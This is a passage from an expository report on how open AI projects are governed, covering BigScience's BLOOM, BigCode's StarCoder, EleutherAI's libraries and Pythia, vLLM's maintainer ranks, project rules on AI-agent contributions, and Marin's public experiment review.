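Within these limits, groups decided by consensus. Before going ahead with a decision, a group was supposed to deal with the concerns of everyone who was affected by it or knew the subject. Chairs met every two weeks so that a decision in one group would not surprise another. Most discussion took place in writing, for the sake of people in distant time zones, and programmers settled many technical matters through pull requests.

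### Who settled things in practice

Over 1,200 people eventually registered, and Akiki and colleagues could trace a direct contribution to the released model, data or software for 365 of them. The others may have read documents, attended meetings or given advice that left no trace. A thousand is therefore roughly the number of people who had access to the discussions, and far fewer made the model.

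The contributors also clustered in certain tasks. The credits at the start of *BLOOM* (Le Scao, Fan and colleagues, 2022) list about 110 people under the dataset, 22 under architecture and training objective, and 18 under the tokeniser. Many names appear more than once.

Hugging Face provided most of the continuity. Linåker and colleagues report that between 12 and 45 people worked on BigScience full-time, that most of the company's employees took part, and that only Hugging Face dealt with the supercomputer's administrators. Its chief science officer, Thomas Wolf, had the final say. This comes from an interview about events some three years earlier, but the organisers' account is consistent with it. Akiki and colleagues, three of whom worked at Hugging Face, write that seeking consensus often conflicted with fixed deadlines, and that the company often solved the problem by assigning resources.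 They doubt that the project would have achieved as much otherwise.

BigScience's working groups should have worked in sequence, setting rules for handling data before searching for sources, and finding sources before cleaning and analysing the text. Because the training dates were fixed, they had to do much of this in parallel. The deadline also meant that somebody had to end some discussions before everyone agreed, and the people best placed to do so were those paid to work on the project every day. One full-time and one part-time programme manager from Hugging Face kept the project on schedule, and the organisers advise later projects to fund such posts from the beginning.

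The lack of a legal body pushed authority in the same direction. The organisers considered founding one several times but decided it would take too long. Staying informal let researchers in companies join without asking their managers to approve a contract. But it also kept away some companies with cautious lawyers, and it meant BigScience could not raise money, hire anyone or pay for licences to use texts. Everything beyond the computing time depended on people's spare hours or an employer's goodwill. Even the main discussions took place on Hugging Face's company chat server, which volunteers joined as guests.

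Volunteers had more authority where the deadline and the machine mattered less. They could start groups that did not contribute to BLOOM, and groups on biomedical and historical texts grew into separate projects. At events for finding new text sources, participants could list material useful for their own research whether or not BLOOM needed it. Thirty legal scholars spent a week examining the law in different countries. The project's ethical charter went through drafts, written comments and fortnightly meetings. Many participants had no time for the debates, so the organisers then asked them about the latest version in a questionnaire. The questionnaire reached more people but gave them less chance to argue over individual points.

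The volunteers influenced the model most through its training data. One working group helped choose the languages and looked for sources in each region. The resulting corpus, ROOTS, combined 498 datasets into 1.6 terabytes of text in 46 natural languages and 13 programming languages. A small team could have filtered an existing web collection instead, but it would have had much less control over which languages and kinds of text went in.

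### How a working group designed BLOOM

The architecture group was explicitly charged with comparing possible designs, choosing one, and working out the best size for the model. About a hundred people had signed up as members. *What Language Model to Train if You Have One Million GPU Hours?* (Le Scao, Wang and colleagues, 2022), the paper on the result, lists 19 authors. Eight of them, including four of the five lead authors, gave Hugging Face as an affiliation, while the group's two chairs came from the French company LightOn and from Ai2. The group published its code, test models and weekly meeting notes.

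The group first had to choose between broad types of transformer, the architecture behind nearly all modern language models. A decoder-only model reads and writes text as a single sequence, with each token depending on those before it. An encoder-decoder model has one part that reads the whole input and another that writes the answer. *What Language Model Architecture and Pretraining Objective Work Best for Zero-Shot Generalization?* (Wang, Roberts and colleagues, 2022), a study from the same working group, trained both kinds on 168 billion tokens and tested them on tasks without any worked examples ("zero-shot"). Straight after pretraining, the decoder-only model scored 44.2 and the encoder-decoder 39.9, while random guessing would have scored 32.9.

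The ranking reversed after multitask finetuning, a form of post-training on many kinds of task at once, and an encoder-decoder pretrained to fill in missing words performed best. The group therefore had to decide at what stage to judge the model before it could use the results to choose a design. Wang and colleagues proposed a compromise of training a decoder-only model first, then adapting a copy to filling in missing words. The adaptation took about 30% of the tokens needed to train such a model from scratch. The BLOOM team trained a decoder-only model and left adaptation for later.

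These experiments used 830,000 hours on Google's own AI chips rather than time on Jean Zay, and one of the two lead authors worked at Google. A volunteer group without such a partner would have had to use a large part of its computing allocation to answer the question, or copy what companies were already doing.

For the finer choices, Le Scao and colleagues trained models with 1.3 billion weights, mostly on 112 billion tokens each, and averaged their zero-shot scores over 27 tasks. Guessing would average 33.3. They chose the smallest size likely to give useful evidence about a model a hundred times larger, because smaller models score too close to chance.

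| Decision | Average scores | What the group did |
|---|---|---|
| Position encoding | ALiBi 43.70, learned 41.71, rotary 41.46, none 41.23 | Chose ALiBi |
| Activation function | SwiGLU 42.95, GELU 42.79 | Chose GELU |
| Languages | English only 41.72, 13 languages 38.55 | Kept many languages |

Scores are comparable within a row, but not always between rows, because the group used different training texts.

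A position encoding gives the model information about word order. With learned encodings, the model learns a separate set of numbers for each position in the text. Rotary encodings rotate the model's internal representations so that attention depends on the distance between tokens. ALiBi instead weakens attention to tokens further away. It scored about two points higher than the next best option, a clear margin given that the other three were within half a point of one another. Ofir Press, who had devised ALiBi with two colleagues, was one of the 19 authors. Anyone with enough computing time could repeat the comparison, so his involvement is less reason for suspicion than it would be in an ordinary committee.

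The group chose its activation function, a small formula applied inside each feed-forward network, partly because of a misleading experiment. SwiGLU scored slightly higher than the older GELU but seemed to run more slowly on Jean Zay's processors, so the group chose GELU. Further tests showed that most of the slowdown came from the width of the SwiGLU network, which the group had reduced to 5,456 to keep the comparison fair. That number divides badly among the parts of a graphics processor, and a different width would have avoided most of the problem. The paper recommends SwiGLU for future models. BLOOM kept GELU but lost little by it, since the two scores differ by only 0.16.

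Tests on small models couldn't settle every question. In a model with 1.3 billion weights, adding a normalisation step after the first layer, which keeps numbers within a steady range, lowered the score from 43.46 to 42.24. The step might still be worth including in a model above 100 billion weights, because models of that size often become unstable during training. But the group could see any such benefit only by training a much larger and more expensive model.

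Training on 13 languages instead of English alone lowered scores on the English tests by 3.2 points, more than any other choice the group measured. The group would have rejected the change at once on English scores alone, but it accepted the loss because the project's goal was a multilingual model. It found some reassurance in a reasoning test in eight languages, where its 1.3-billion-weight model scored 44.47, level with a somewhat larger multilingual model trained on over four times as much text. In a further series of models, the smallest got worse at Malayalam, Odia and Telugu towards the end of training, while the largest, with about 6 billion weights, kept improving in every language.

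The tests still favoured English in a less obvious way. BLOOM was meant for 46 natural languages, but the group chose its position encoding and activation function by training models on English text and comparing their scores on English tasks. Testing in other languages was harder because somebody had to write new prompts for each one. For its multilingual comparison, the group borrowed a workaround that used English prompts with examples in other languages. These experiments don't show whether the same encoding would have scored best in Hindi or Arabic, though it quite possibly would have.

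### From processor-hours to 176 billion weights

The team calculated the model's final size mostly from the computing time available. IDRIS had reserved 52 groups of eight Nvidia A100 processors for 18 weeks. The team set four groups aside as spares, which left 384 processors for 3,024 hours, or 1,161,216 processor-hours. It estimated that this would allow about 3.9 × 10²³ operations, given the speed it expected and a margin for faults.

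A formula based on English-only experiments suggested spending this budget on a model with 392 billion weights and just 165 billion tokens of text. The group treated that as an upper limit on size. It wanted 300 to 400 billion tokens, so that languages with a small share of the corpus would still get a reasonable amount of training. Rearranging C = 6ND gives the number of weights the budget allows:

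N = C / 6D

With D at 350 billion tokens, N is 3.9 × 10²³ divided by 2.1 × 10¹², or about 185 billion weights, which is within the group's own range of 160 to 200 billion. The concern for smaller languages, which the engineers could express as a number of tokens, thus more than halved the size of the model.

The group then timed 20 possible layouts on the machine and compared three closely. It rejected the fastest as riskier because one component was much larger than in other published models. Of the other two, it chose the one with 70 layers and 176 billion weights over the one with 82 layers because the 70-layer model trained about 3% faster and would answer users more quickly.

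While this work was under way, other researchers published a better formula for dividing a budget between model size and training data. By that formula, the budget would have been best spent on about 50 billion weights and a trillion tokens. Le Scao and colleagues reply that they could hardly have done this, since they did not have a trillion tokens of good multilingual text. The reply is fair but incomplete. The founders had been thinking of a model of around 100 billion weights since their first talks with the supercomputing centre, and the group's job was to find the best model for the whole budget. A much smaller model would have been easier for volunteers to run and adapt afterwards.

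### The case against committees, and the reply

At the end of the project, the organisers surveyed participants, but only 24 replied, about 2% of those who had registered. Most rated the project as a whole very highly. They also rated communication within working groups highly, but communication between groups much lower. Some who had joined late found the many groups and channels confusing, and some respondents disliked the dominance of English. When asked what to do differently, most wanted a bit more steering, more funding or the chance to join earlier. Almost 70% said they would join a similar project, and nobody ruled it out.

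Too few people answered for the percentages to mean much, and those who had stopped participating were probably the least likely to respond. The wish for more steering is more interesting because it came from people who had mostly enjoyed an open, loosely run project. They wanted somebody to make more of the decisions, or at least to make them sooner.

A representative of EleutherAI, another volunteer community that makes open models, put the complaint more strongly to Linåker and colleagues. The interviewee said that BigScience "was done by committee", which "was not a great way to govern a research project" and took a great deal of work and time. The interviewee argued that when a decision has to guide dozens of people, they end up looking for a compromise, which is not the same as agreement. EleutherAI keeps firmer control of its main software, so the interviewee was defending a different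 way of working, but several people from EleutherAI had also contributed to BLOOM and knew the project from inside.

Akiki and colleagues, who helped organise BigScience, concede that a few modelling groups, the engineers and some people to filter an existing collection of web text could have trained a multilingual model with far fewer participants. They say this would have missed the project's purpose, which was to have linguists, lawyers, philosophers and people from many countries help shape a large model before it was trained. Besides BLOOM and ROOTS, BigScience produced at least 16 papers and a licence restricting harmful uses, and led to a European project on speech. Contributors also took code and techniques from the workshop to companies such as Mistral and Cohere, and Hugging Face used what it had learned to improve its website and software.

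The two sides are partly judging different things. BigScience was a slow and labour-intensive way to make a language model, as its own organisers say. It did better at getting more kinds of people to study one, although most of the survey's respondents had a background in computer science and mostly worked with others like them. The architecture group's record also suggests that "committee" is too broad a description. That small group had a clear question, a budget and an agreed test, and it made its choices without much trouble. The harder problems arose between groups, where people had to weigh a legal doubt against a deadline, or the quality of a corpus against its breadth, and could not use a score to decide which mattered more.

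### What Hugging Face changed in BigCode

Hugging Face's next large collaboration, BigCode, kept the open invitation but dropped much of the rest of BigScience's structure. It was announced in September 2022 and aimed to make a language model for writing computer programs. Harm de Vries of ServiceNow, an American business-software company, was inspired by BigScience and proposed the idea to Wolf. The two companies, but not the volunteers, were parties to a research agreement that set the scope of the work and the terms for inviting others.

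| | BigScience | BigCode |
|---|---|---|
| Host | Hugging Face | Hugging Face and ServiceNow |
| Main computing | French public supercomputer | The two companies' own machines |
| Steering committee | Everyone advises; a second part can veto uses of the machine | A small group manages the project and breaks ties |
| Participants | Over 1,200 | 675 by May 2023 |
| Largest model | 176 billion weights | 15.5 billion weights |

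*The BigCode Project Governance Card* (Hughes, de Vries and colleagues, 2023) describes who was in charge much more plainly than the BigScience rules did. De Vries and Leandro von Werra of Hugging Face jointly led a steering committee that made decisions and managed the project, including its research strategy and publication plans. At first, the core team that supported them came entirely from the two companies. Anyone accepted into the project could join a working group and take part in its decisions. If a group could not reach a decision, the question went to its leader and, as a last resort, to the steering committee. New groups needed the committee's approval.

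The card also states that all technical governance took place within the working groups and task forces. This may describe the daily work fairly, but the companies had already made the largest technical choices. Before the announcement, they had decided to match Codex, an OpenAI model for programming, and had picked two tests for comparing the models. ServiceNow had already spent several months downloading public code from GitHub. Participants then changed parts of the plan. They saw that two tests were not enough and worked on a much wider set, and legal specialists helped identify 193 licences that allowed the project to use the code.

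BigCode's narrower goal made its success easier to judge. The community trained a small model, SantaCoder, in the last two months of 2022, and StarCoder, with 15.5 billion weights, between January and April 2023. StarCoder matched or beat the available version of Codex on a range of programming tests. It had less than a tenth of BLOOM's weights but was trained on about three times as much text, in line with newer advice on how to divide computing power between model size and training data. Training took 320,256 processor-hours, little more than a quarter of BLOOM's allocation.

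BigCode also shows that authority can be divided very differently from labour. Hughes and colleagues estimate that the companies contributed the equivalent of six full-time employees, and that volunteers together put in at least as much time. Yet one person from each company led the committee that had the final say. No public body could veto the use of the machines any longer, because the companies owned or rented them. Eight of the card's nine authors worked for those companies, so it is good evidence of the formal arrangement but weaker evidence of how volunteers experienced it.

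### A say for people who never joined

BigCode spread authority further than BigScience in one respect, by giving programmers outside the project a right to decide whether their code stayed in its training data. The training collection, The Stack, contained only code under permissive licences, which let others reuse it with few conditions. But many programmers had chosen those licences before anyone trained language models on code, so the organisers did not assume that a licence settled the question of consent. They built a website where programmers could check whether The Stack included their code and ask for its removal.

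The right belonged to the owner of a repository, the folder that holds a project on GitHub. The organisers copied GitHub's rules and could check requests automatically by comparing user names. Someone who had contributed to another person's repository had no separate right. An owner also could not easily remove copies that others had made, since the licence allowed copying.

Forty-four people had opted out by the time the team prepared StarCoder's data. That could mean most programmers were content, or most had never heard of The Stack. BigCode members also spoke with 50 people in interviews and workshops, mainly from North America and Europe. Most felt neutral or positive about the use of their code, and none wanted to withdraw it. But BigCode had found them through research institutes and events devoted to open data and open technology, where such views are common. Some of those who did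 opt out objected to being included by default and said that BigCode should have asked first. Owners could remove their repositories but could not change that default, which the project's organisers had set.

Timing further limited the right to opt out. The Stack came out in October 2022, and the removal form followed in November. Some developers who wanted to opt out could not do so while models were already in training, according to *BigCode*, an article on the OECD's AI policy website. The organisers promised regular updates, planned for every three months, and required people who downloaded the collection to move to the latest permitted version. Removal therefore protected an owner's code from use in future models trained by people who followed the terms, but it did not change StarCoder's weights once training was over.

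## EleutherAI and vLLM: who may change shared software

Many groups use the same few programs to train models, test them and run them for users, so whoever may change one of these programs affects work far outside their own project. EleutherAI maintains shared software for training and testing models, and vLLM is the most widely used open-source program for running them. Developers can change this software line by line, unlike a set of weights, so its maintainers can use the older open-source ways of dividing authority.

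### From a chat server to a non-profit

Connor Leahy, Leo Gao and Sid Black started EleutherAI in July 2020 as a server on the chat service Discord. OpenAI had just built GPT-3 and kept its weights private, and the group wanted an open equivalent. EleutherAI was not a legal entity and had no employees, so members led whatever they were willing to work on. Google, and later the cloud company CoreWeave, supplied the computing time. The volunteers used it to make GPT-Neo and GPT-J in 2021 and GPT-NeoX-20B, with 20 billion weights, in early 2022.

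Two of the founders, Leahy and Black, then helped start Conjecture, an AI safety company, and the third, Gao, went to OpenAI. In early 2023 EleutherAI became a non-profit research institute under Stella Biderman, who had already led much of its research. Donors, including Stability AI and Hugging Face, paid for full-time staff. The institute turned from making ever larger models to studying how models work.

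In spring 2023, EleutherAI's staff and volunteers still overlapped. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023), its main paper that spring, lists 13 authors. Ten gave EleutherAI as an affiliation, and five of those ten also named a university or another employer. Biderman, for example, also named the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton. But salaries gave some members far more time than others, and they became the natural people to maintain software that needed attention every week.

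### Two libraries and everything else

EleutherAI's core team makes the final decisions about two libraries of reusable code. GPT-NeoX spreads the training of a large model over many processors, and the LM Evaluation Harness runs a model through standard tests and reports its scores. EleutherAI's representative told Linåker and colleagues that dozens of organisations rely on GPT-NeoX in their daily work and thousands rely on the Harness. The team welcomes suggestions, but the representative said "we are the decision makers". The team retains control to keep the design consistent and avoid breaking what others have built. For example, a new default setting might help the person who proposed it but disrupt somebody else's training run without warning.

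Outsiders still write important parts of the code. One group that had won time on Summit, an American government supercomputer, adapted GPT-NeoX to run there and contributed its changes so that others could do the same. Tim Dettmers, who invented a method for fine-tuning models on modest hardware, helped make it work with the library. Contributing changes saves work, because anyone who keeps a private version has to update it whenever the main one changes. But if the core team refuses a change, its author can easily fork the library.

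EleutherAI's volunteers decide much more in its other projects. They can open a Discord channel, find collaborators and run their own project. Some also lead official projects. When someone suggests an idea that the staff like but have no time for, the staff ask whether that person wants to lead it. The representative, who had criticised BigScience's committees, described governance as a set of tools for different needs. By this reasoning, only the Harness needs a gatekeeper, because a bad change to it can invalidate results in many laboratories, while a failed experiment in a Discord channel wastes a few people's time.

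The representative also said that a non-profit, unlike a company, has no interest in making others depend on it. That is partly true. EleutherAI has no shareholders to satisfy, but donors and computing partners notice how many people use its software.

### Pythia, a design that followed from a question

In most projects, people argue about the design because they want the best model they can afford. EleutherAI's researchers instead made Pythia, a set of 16 language models, to study how a model's abilities and faults develop during training, and whether small and large models develop in the same way. Biderman and colleagues found that no existing set of models suited this research. Some of Meta's OPT models had only two public checkpoints, and some of the BLOOM models had only eight.

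The team based most of the design on this question. It trained models of eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion weights, on the Pile, a large collection of English text that EleutherAI had assembled. It trained eight more on a copy of the Pile without near-duplicates. Within each set of eight, the team trained every model on the same text in the same order, so researchers can compare a small model with a large one at the same point in training.

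Each training step covered 2,097,152 tokens, and each model trained for 143,000 steps, or about 300 billion tokens. The team saved the weights before the first step, after steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and then after every thousandth step, for a total of 1 + 10 + 143 = 154 checkpoints per model. The early checkpoints are close together because a model changes fastest at the start.

The team accepted limits on how it could improve individual models. It used the same number of tokens per step for every size, although most researchers thought small models needed fewer. It also gave every model an arrangement of layers that experts advised against for models with fewer than 6 billion weights. The researchers expected the small models to perform worse as a result, but these models did about as well as OPT models of the same size. A contributor who found better settings for the smallest model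 could not have used them, because it would no longer have been comparable with the others.

The design let Biderman and colleagues run experiments that had been impractical before. They found that whether a passage came early or late in training made no difference to how likely a model was to memorise it. They also used saved checkpoints to repeat the last 7% of training and, in a separate run, the last 21%, with most pronouns changed to feminine ones. The models then showed less gender bias on the test the researchers had chosen.

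Outsiders can do the same without asking EleutherAI, since the checkpoints, the data and its order are all public. By the formula C = 6ND, training the full 12-billion-weight model would take about 24,000 hours on an H100 processor at the speed Hugging Face reached with SmolLM3, but repeating only the last 7% would take about 1,700. EleutherAI alone decided how to build Pythia, but its choices reduce the computing other researchers need.

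### How test code steers research

Few users of the Harness think of its maintainers as having power over research, but a program that measures progress also has to define it. Suppose a test offers four answers to a question. The Harness usually doesn't ask the model to write anything. It presents the question in a fixed form of words, adds each answer in turn, and has the model calculate how likely that answer is as a continuation. For an answer *a* made up of several tokens, the score is

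log P(a) = Σ log p(aᵢ | question, a₁ … aᵢ₋₁)

and the answer with the highest score counts as the model's choice. Long answers tend to score lower simply because they have more tokens, so a programmer may divide by length. The programmer also chooses the wording, the number of worked examples to show first, and whether to score an answer's letter or its full text.

These details can change which model looks better. In 2023 Hugging Face investigated why Meta's largest Llama model scored so low on Hugging Face's public ranking of open models, which ran on the Harness. On MMLU, a popular test of general knowledge, the model scored about 64 out of 100 with the test's original code and about 49 with the Harness's version at the time. The original code compared the letters A to D, while the Harness compared the full answers. Falcon, a smaller rival from Abu Dhabi, scored about 56 with the original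 code and 53 with the Harness, so the two programs ranked the models in opposite order. Both methods are reasonable, and EleutherAI's developers later changed theirs to follow the original.

Developers keep the changes that raise their scores, so the tests influence what they build. BigScience's architecture group, for instance, used scores from the Harness to design BLOOM. The Harness affected Pythia more directly. Biderman and colleagues considered training the models on many languages but decided against it because they felt unqualified to judge the quality of multilingual text, there was no standard multilingual corpus, and they had no multilingual test framework nearly as comprehensive as the Harness. EleutherAI's earlier work on English tests thus made English easier to study than other languages.

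People who disagree with the choice of tests can add their own. Masakhane, a volunteer network for African languages, combined existing datasets into a benchmark, AfroBench, and invites others to send in results for models it has not tried. Groups that test models for dangerous behaviour have also written their own tools. But a new test takes time to matter, because researchers want scores they can compare with those in earlier papers. The Harness's maintainers can't tell anyone what to study, but their choice of tests makes some questions much easier to answer than others.

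### Ranks in vLLM

vLLM loads a trained model onto processors and uses it to answer many users' requests at once. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, started it in 2023, and it has grown extremely fast. In June 2026 its maintainers accepted 1,918 changes, about 64 a day, according to Luu (2026), in *Keeping vLLM Production Quality*. A change that works on one type of processor may fail on another, or slightly alter the answers a model gives. The right to accept changes therefore carries a lot of responsibility, and few of the people who write code for vLLM have it.

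| Rank | People | What they may decide | How they get the rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contributor | 270 in one 2026 release | What to propose | By opening a pull request |
| Committer | 51 | Which changes to accept, usually in their own area | By nomination and a vote of committers |
| Core maintainer, or project lead | 12 | Roadmap, technical direction and release strategy | No written procedure |
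| Lead maintainer | 5 | Disputes, overall strategy and the governance rules | No written procedure |

The ranks are nested, so the five lead maintainers are also core maintainers and committers. The first figure comes from vLLM's *Release v0.28.0*, which had 270 contributors, 76 of them new. The second comes from vLLM's *Committers*. The powers come from vLLM's *Governance Process*, which also states a preference for "informal, meritocratic norms over formal policies".

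To make a contributor a committer, an existing committer nominates them on a private mailing list with links to their work, and the other committers discuss the nomination and vote. If several people share a concern, they can stop the nomination and agree on what the candidate should do before trying again. Otherwise, there are two weeks for final objections, and the nominator needs the lead maintainers' agreement before sending the invitation. No fixed number of contributions is required, but past committers had typically written about 30 substantial pull requests and reviewed about 10 by other people.

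The rules are much vaguer about how someone loses committer status. Nine former committers have emeritus status, which vLLM gives to people who contributed significantly but are "no longer active". No rule specifies how long someone must be inactive, whereas Python's developers wrote down a period of two years. There is also no rule for how the other committers could remove one who behaved badly and refused to leave.

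A pull request needs approval from at least one committer, and normally from whoever owns that part of the code. A few light checks run automatically, but the full tests start only when a committer thinks the change is ready. These tests can involve over a hundred separate jobs on donated processors, so a contributor whom no committer notices can't show that the code works on all those processors.

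The 12 core maintainers meet weekly and publish a roadmap every quarter. People may work on other things, but vLLM warns that topics missing from the roadmap may get less attention from reviewers. Changes can't go in without review, so the roadmap strongly influences what gets added. If the core maintainers can't agree, the five lead maintainers decide. These five also settle contested nominations and can change the governance rules. Python's core team can elect and remove its steering council, but vLLM's rules include no elections, terms of office or method for resolving disagreements among the five.

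vLLM's developers have made their release checks stricter after a faulty release. In May 2026 version 0.20.0 passed its tests, but one well-known model failed on some new Nvidia processors and another ran far too slowly. The developers released two emergency fixes within days. A version now has to pass the full tests, a speed test and an accuracy test before release, and Luu writes that the release manager would rather miss a date than waive one of them. The accuracy test uses EleutherAI's Harness, so volunteers and staff at a small non-profit have written part of the standard for software that large companies depend on.

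### Rank belongs to individuals, but individuals have employers

Under vLLM's rules, committer status "belongs to individuals, not companies", and nobody can buy a seat in governance by paying for processors or sponsoring an event. A committer who changes jobs keeps the status, and the old employer can't appoint a replacement. A person can also become a committer without a company's backing. Cyrus Leung, whom Luu thanks as an independent contributor, is a committer who maintains image and audio input and much of the software's interface with its users.

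Such people are rare, however. Luu names 60 people who helped with vLLM's testing and lists only two as independent. Fifteen work at Red Hat, and seven each at Meta, Nvidia and Inferact. Writing 30 substantial pull requests takes months, and few people can spare that much time unless somebody pays them. Several committers maintain support for their own employer's products. vLLM (2025) describes the developers as "a network of sponsored volunteers" and says the organisations behind them contribute "strategic direction" as well as code. That is hard to reconcile with a strict separation between companies and governance.

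vLLM's core maintainers are even more concentrated in a few companies. In January 2026 several of vLLM's creators announced Inferact, a company that had raised $150 million at a valuation of $800 million (Mo, Kwon and colleagues, *Inferact Launched*, 2026). *Inferact*, a page by Lightspeed, one of the company's main investors, names Simon Mo, Woosuk Kwon, Kaichao You and Roger Wang as co-founders. All four are core maintainers of vLLM, as is Nick Hill, who also works at Inferact. Inferact thus employs at least five of the 12 core maintainers, Red Hat three and Meta at least one.

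Mo, Kwon and You are also three of the five lead maintainers, who settle disputes and can rewrite the rules, so founders of the same company hold a majority. Under Python's limit of two council members per employer, one of the three would have to step down. vLLM's rule stops companies from buying a seat because it requires people to earn their rank, but it doesn't restrict whom they work for afterwards, so a company can hire people who already hold seats, or those people can start a company.

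Inferact's founders promise that vLLM will stay open and that their improvements will "flow back to the community". SiliconANGLE (2026) reads their announcement as a hint that the company will sell a version customers can use without managing any machines. If so, the founders will regularly have to decide whether to put an improvement in the shared software or in the paid service. They may well decide fairly, but no rule requires them to let someone else decide.

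Other companies provide a check on Inferact's founders. Robert Shaw of Red Hat is a lead maintainer, and Smith signs *Project Update* as both a core maintainer of vLLM and a chief architect at Red Hat. Red Hat calls its own contributions to the software "leading". Smith counts more than 2,000 contributors from over 50 companies. Red Hat, Meta and Nvidia all employ people who know the code well, so they could develop a fork if Inferact's founders began to favour their own business. A fork would be expensive and would split the community, but nobody would have to repeat a training run that took millions of processor-hours.

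### How written rules change

vLLM's rules are unusual in their detail about committers and their silence about the people at the top. Governance files in general tend to list more roles and actions over time, as Noori, Chakraborti and colleagues found. Noori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Human Behavioral Baseline for Collective Governance in Software Projects*, measured how much, using files from 710 projects between 2013 and 2022. In only 279 of the 637 projects with two versions to compare did the versions date from different days, so more than half had apparently written their rules and left them alone.

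The researchers used software to break each file into short statements with up to four parts. In "contributors must disclose AI assistance", for example, the role is "contributors", the action is "disclose", the object is "AI assistance", and "must" marks it as a requirement. They grouped similar roles and actions and counted the groups. The average number of roles per project rose from 3.46 to 3.95, and the average number of actions rose from 3.86 to 4.46. Part of the increase came from longer files. When the researchers drew equal numbers of statements from both versions, each average rose by a little over 0.2.

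They also measured how evenly a file divides its attention, using entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of statements about role or action i. If a file divides its statements equally between two roles, H is 1 bit. If 90% concern one role, H is about 0.47 bits. Average H rose from 1.775 to 1.866 for roles and from 1.905 to 1.979 for actions, so statements became slightly more evenly spread across both. The mix of "may", "should" and "must" hardly changed.

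These changes are real but small, and the study is mainly useful as a baseline. Its records end in 2022, before AI agents wrote much code, so researchers can repeat the measurements to see whether agents have changed how projects describe authority.

### Code written by AI agents

An AI agent can now read a project's code, write a change, test it and open a pull request. This makes contributions easy to produce, but a maintainer still has to work out whether each one is correct and worth having. Developers of the shell tool Oh My Zsh say that "review is the bottleneck". The most heated dispute was over Node.js, widely used software for running web programs, where a member of the technical steering committee submitted 19,000 lines written with Anthropic's Claude Code. More than 80 developers signed a petition to ban AI-assisted contributions.

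Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *To Ban or not to Ban?*, studied the rules that 67 projects and communities had adopted by February 2026. They screened the 800 most popular repositories on GitHub, found 37 with explicit rules on AI contributions, and followed links from those to 30 more. They sorted the projects by their main approach:

| Approach | Projects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Keep AI-made work out | 14 | QEMU declines it because its copyright status is unsettled |
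| Accept it on special conditions | 40 | llama.cpp requires contributors to disclose all use of AI |
| Apply the same standards to all work | 13 | curl holds contributors to the same duties with or without AI |

Twenty-three projects combined elements of more than one category. Of the projects that accept AI-made work on conditions, 43% refuse some kinds of it, such as pull requests that an agent generated entirely. To protect reviewers' time, Jaeger limits how many pull requests a newcomer may have open at once, and tldraw has stopped taking outside pull requests until GitHub offers better controls. The developers of curl stopped paying rewards for reports of security flaws because the money encouraged people to send in invented ones.

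The counts don't measure how common each approach is, since Yang and colleagues looked for projects that already had rules. They also couldn't tell how strictly maintainers enforce those rules. But the projects that admit AI-made code largely agree that the person who submits the work is responsible for it. CloudNativePG, a database project, holds only the human contributor responsible and never accepts "The AI generated it" as an answer. At vLLM, the person who submits a change must review every line, run the relevant tests and disclose the use of AI. vLLM also forbids pull requests that come purely from an agent.

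Maintainers can hold contributors accountable by questioning them, closing their pull requests and eventually banning them. But if a fault appears a year later, the contributor may have left, and the maintainers will have to repair it. They have good reason, then, to ask for evidence before they accept a change. *Making Agent-Mediated Contributions Governable* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 50 repositories and found that many had instructions for agents or scattered rules about AI, but none had a project-wide system setting out what evidence a contributor must provide and who checks it.

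They propose a file in which a project sorts its code by risk. A documentation fix might need only a short note, while a change to the login system would need test results and a signed statement that a human has inspected it. Agents may prepare the evidence and point out gaps, but a human maintainer decides whether to accept a change. In a trial with 15 people, reviewers who had this material identified the correct risk level in 37 of 38 cases, compared with 15 of 37 without it. This result is less impressive than it looks because the material is designed to display the risk level. The trial did not measure whether reviewers caught more faulty code.

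vLLM's developers already let an agent propose the reversal of other people's work. Every night, a program runs the full tests, looks for new failures, searches the day's changes for the cause and prepares a pull request that would undo it. It produces about 1.5 of these a day. Luu reports that it identifies the right failure and the right change about 70% of the time, so a maintainer has to check each one before accepting it.

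## Marin: experiments proposed and reviewed in public

Marin's developers train language models using the methods of open-source software. They propose, review and record experiments on GitHub, where anyone can read the discussion and join in. Percy Liang, a computer scientist at Stanford University, created the project in 2024, and it went public in May 2025. Kilaru and Hall (2025), in *Stanford’s Marin foundation model*, describe it as an "open lab" that shares the whole research process, including data, settings and training logs, as well as the finished model. Few projects are this open, so Marin is a good case for studying whether people who can follow every decision also get to make some of them.

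### From an idea to a training run

Suppose a contributor thinks that a new optimiser, the part of a training program that turns measured errors into changes to the weights, would work faster than the usual one. Under Marin's guidelines, the contributor first opens an issue, a public discussion page on GitHub, to describe the change, the size of the test models and the measurements to use, and to predict the result. The prediction serves as preregistration because it is public before any results exist, so nobody can later claim to have expected something else. Each issue has one person responsible for it and a label showing whether the work is for this week, this quarter or later.

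The contributor then writes the experiment as code and opens a pull request. It must include a tiny version that runs on a single graphics processor, to show that the code works, and a "dry run" that estimates the cost of the full experiment without training anything. A reviewer judges the code and the tiny run, and can check the estimate before anyone spends the money. One example in the guidelines compares three optimisers on models with 1.4 billion weights, each trained on 28 billion tokens. By the formula C = 6ND, training each model would take about 2.4 × 10²⁰ operations, or roughly 260 hours on an H100 processor at the speed Hugging Face reached with SmolLM3. All three would take nearly 800 hours, so a reviewer who approves the code also approves a fair amount of spending.

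After approval, the full experiment runs, and anyone can follow its measurements on a public tracking site. The contributor adds the results and an analysis to the original issue, whether or not the idea worked.

Many ideas didn't work. Marin's *Selected Experiment Reports* lists three attempts to improve the last phase of training with cleaner versions of Wikipedia, scientific papers and Stack Exchange pages, all with the conclusion "No major improvement compared to control". A well-known method for carrying settings over from small models to large ones was "not worth it compared to our heuristic version". Companies rarely publish results like these, and other groups can save computing time by reading them. The list is incomplete, because people curate what a script collects, and some entries have no conclusion. It also contains little information about who made the decisions. For example,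 the entry on the choice of tokeniser concludes "Llama3 tokenizer is the best" and links to the measurements, but doesn't name whoever found them good enough.

### Who approves the work and who gets the processors

The guidelines explain what happens "if the PR is approved", but not who approves it. Marin's instructions for contributors cover part of this. Newcomers ask for a review on the project's chat server or tag a maintainer. Maintainers welcome missing features and fixes for serious bugs, but are unlikely to accept spelling corrections or speculative reorganisations of the code. They use AI agents and let contributors use them too, but they don't want changes an agent made in a single attempt, because "if your agent can do it in one shot, so can ours". The instructions contain nothing like vLLM's procedure for promoting a contributor.

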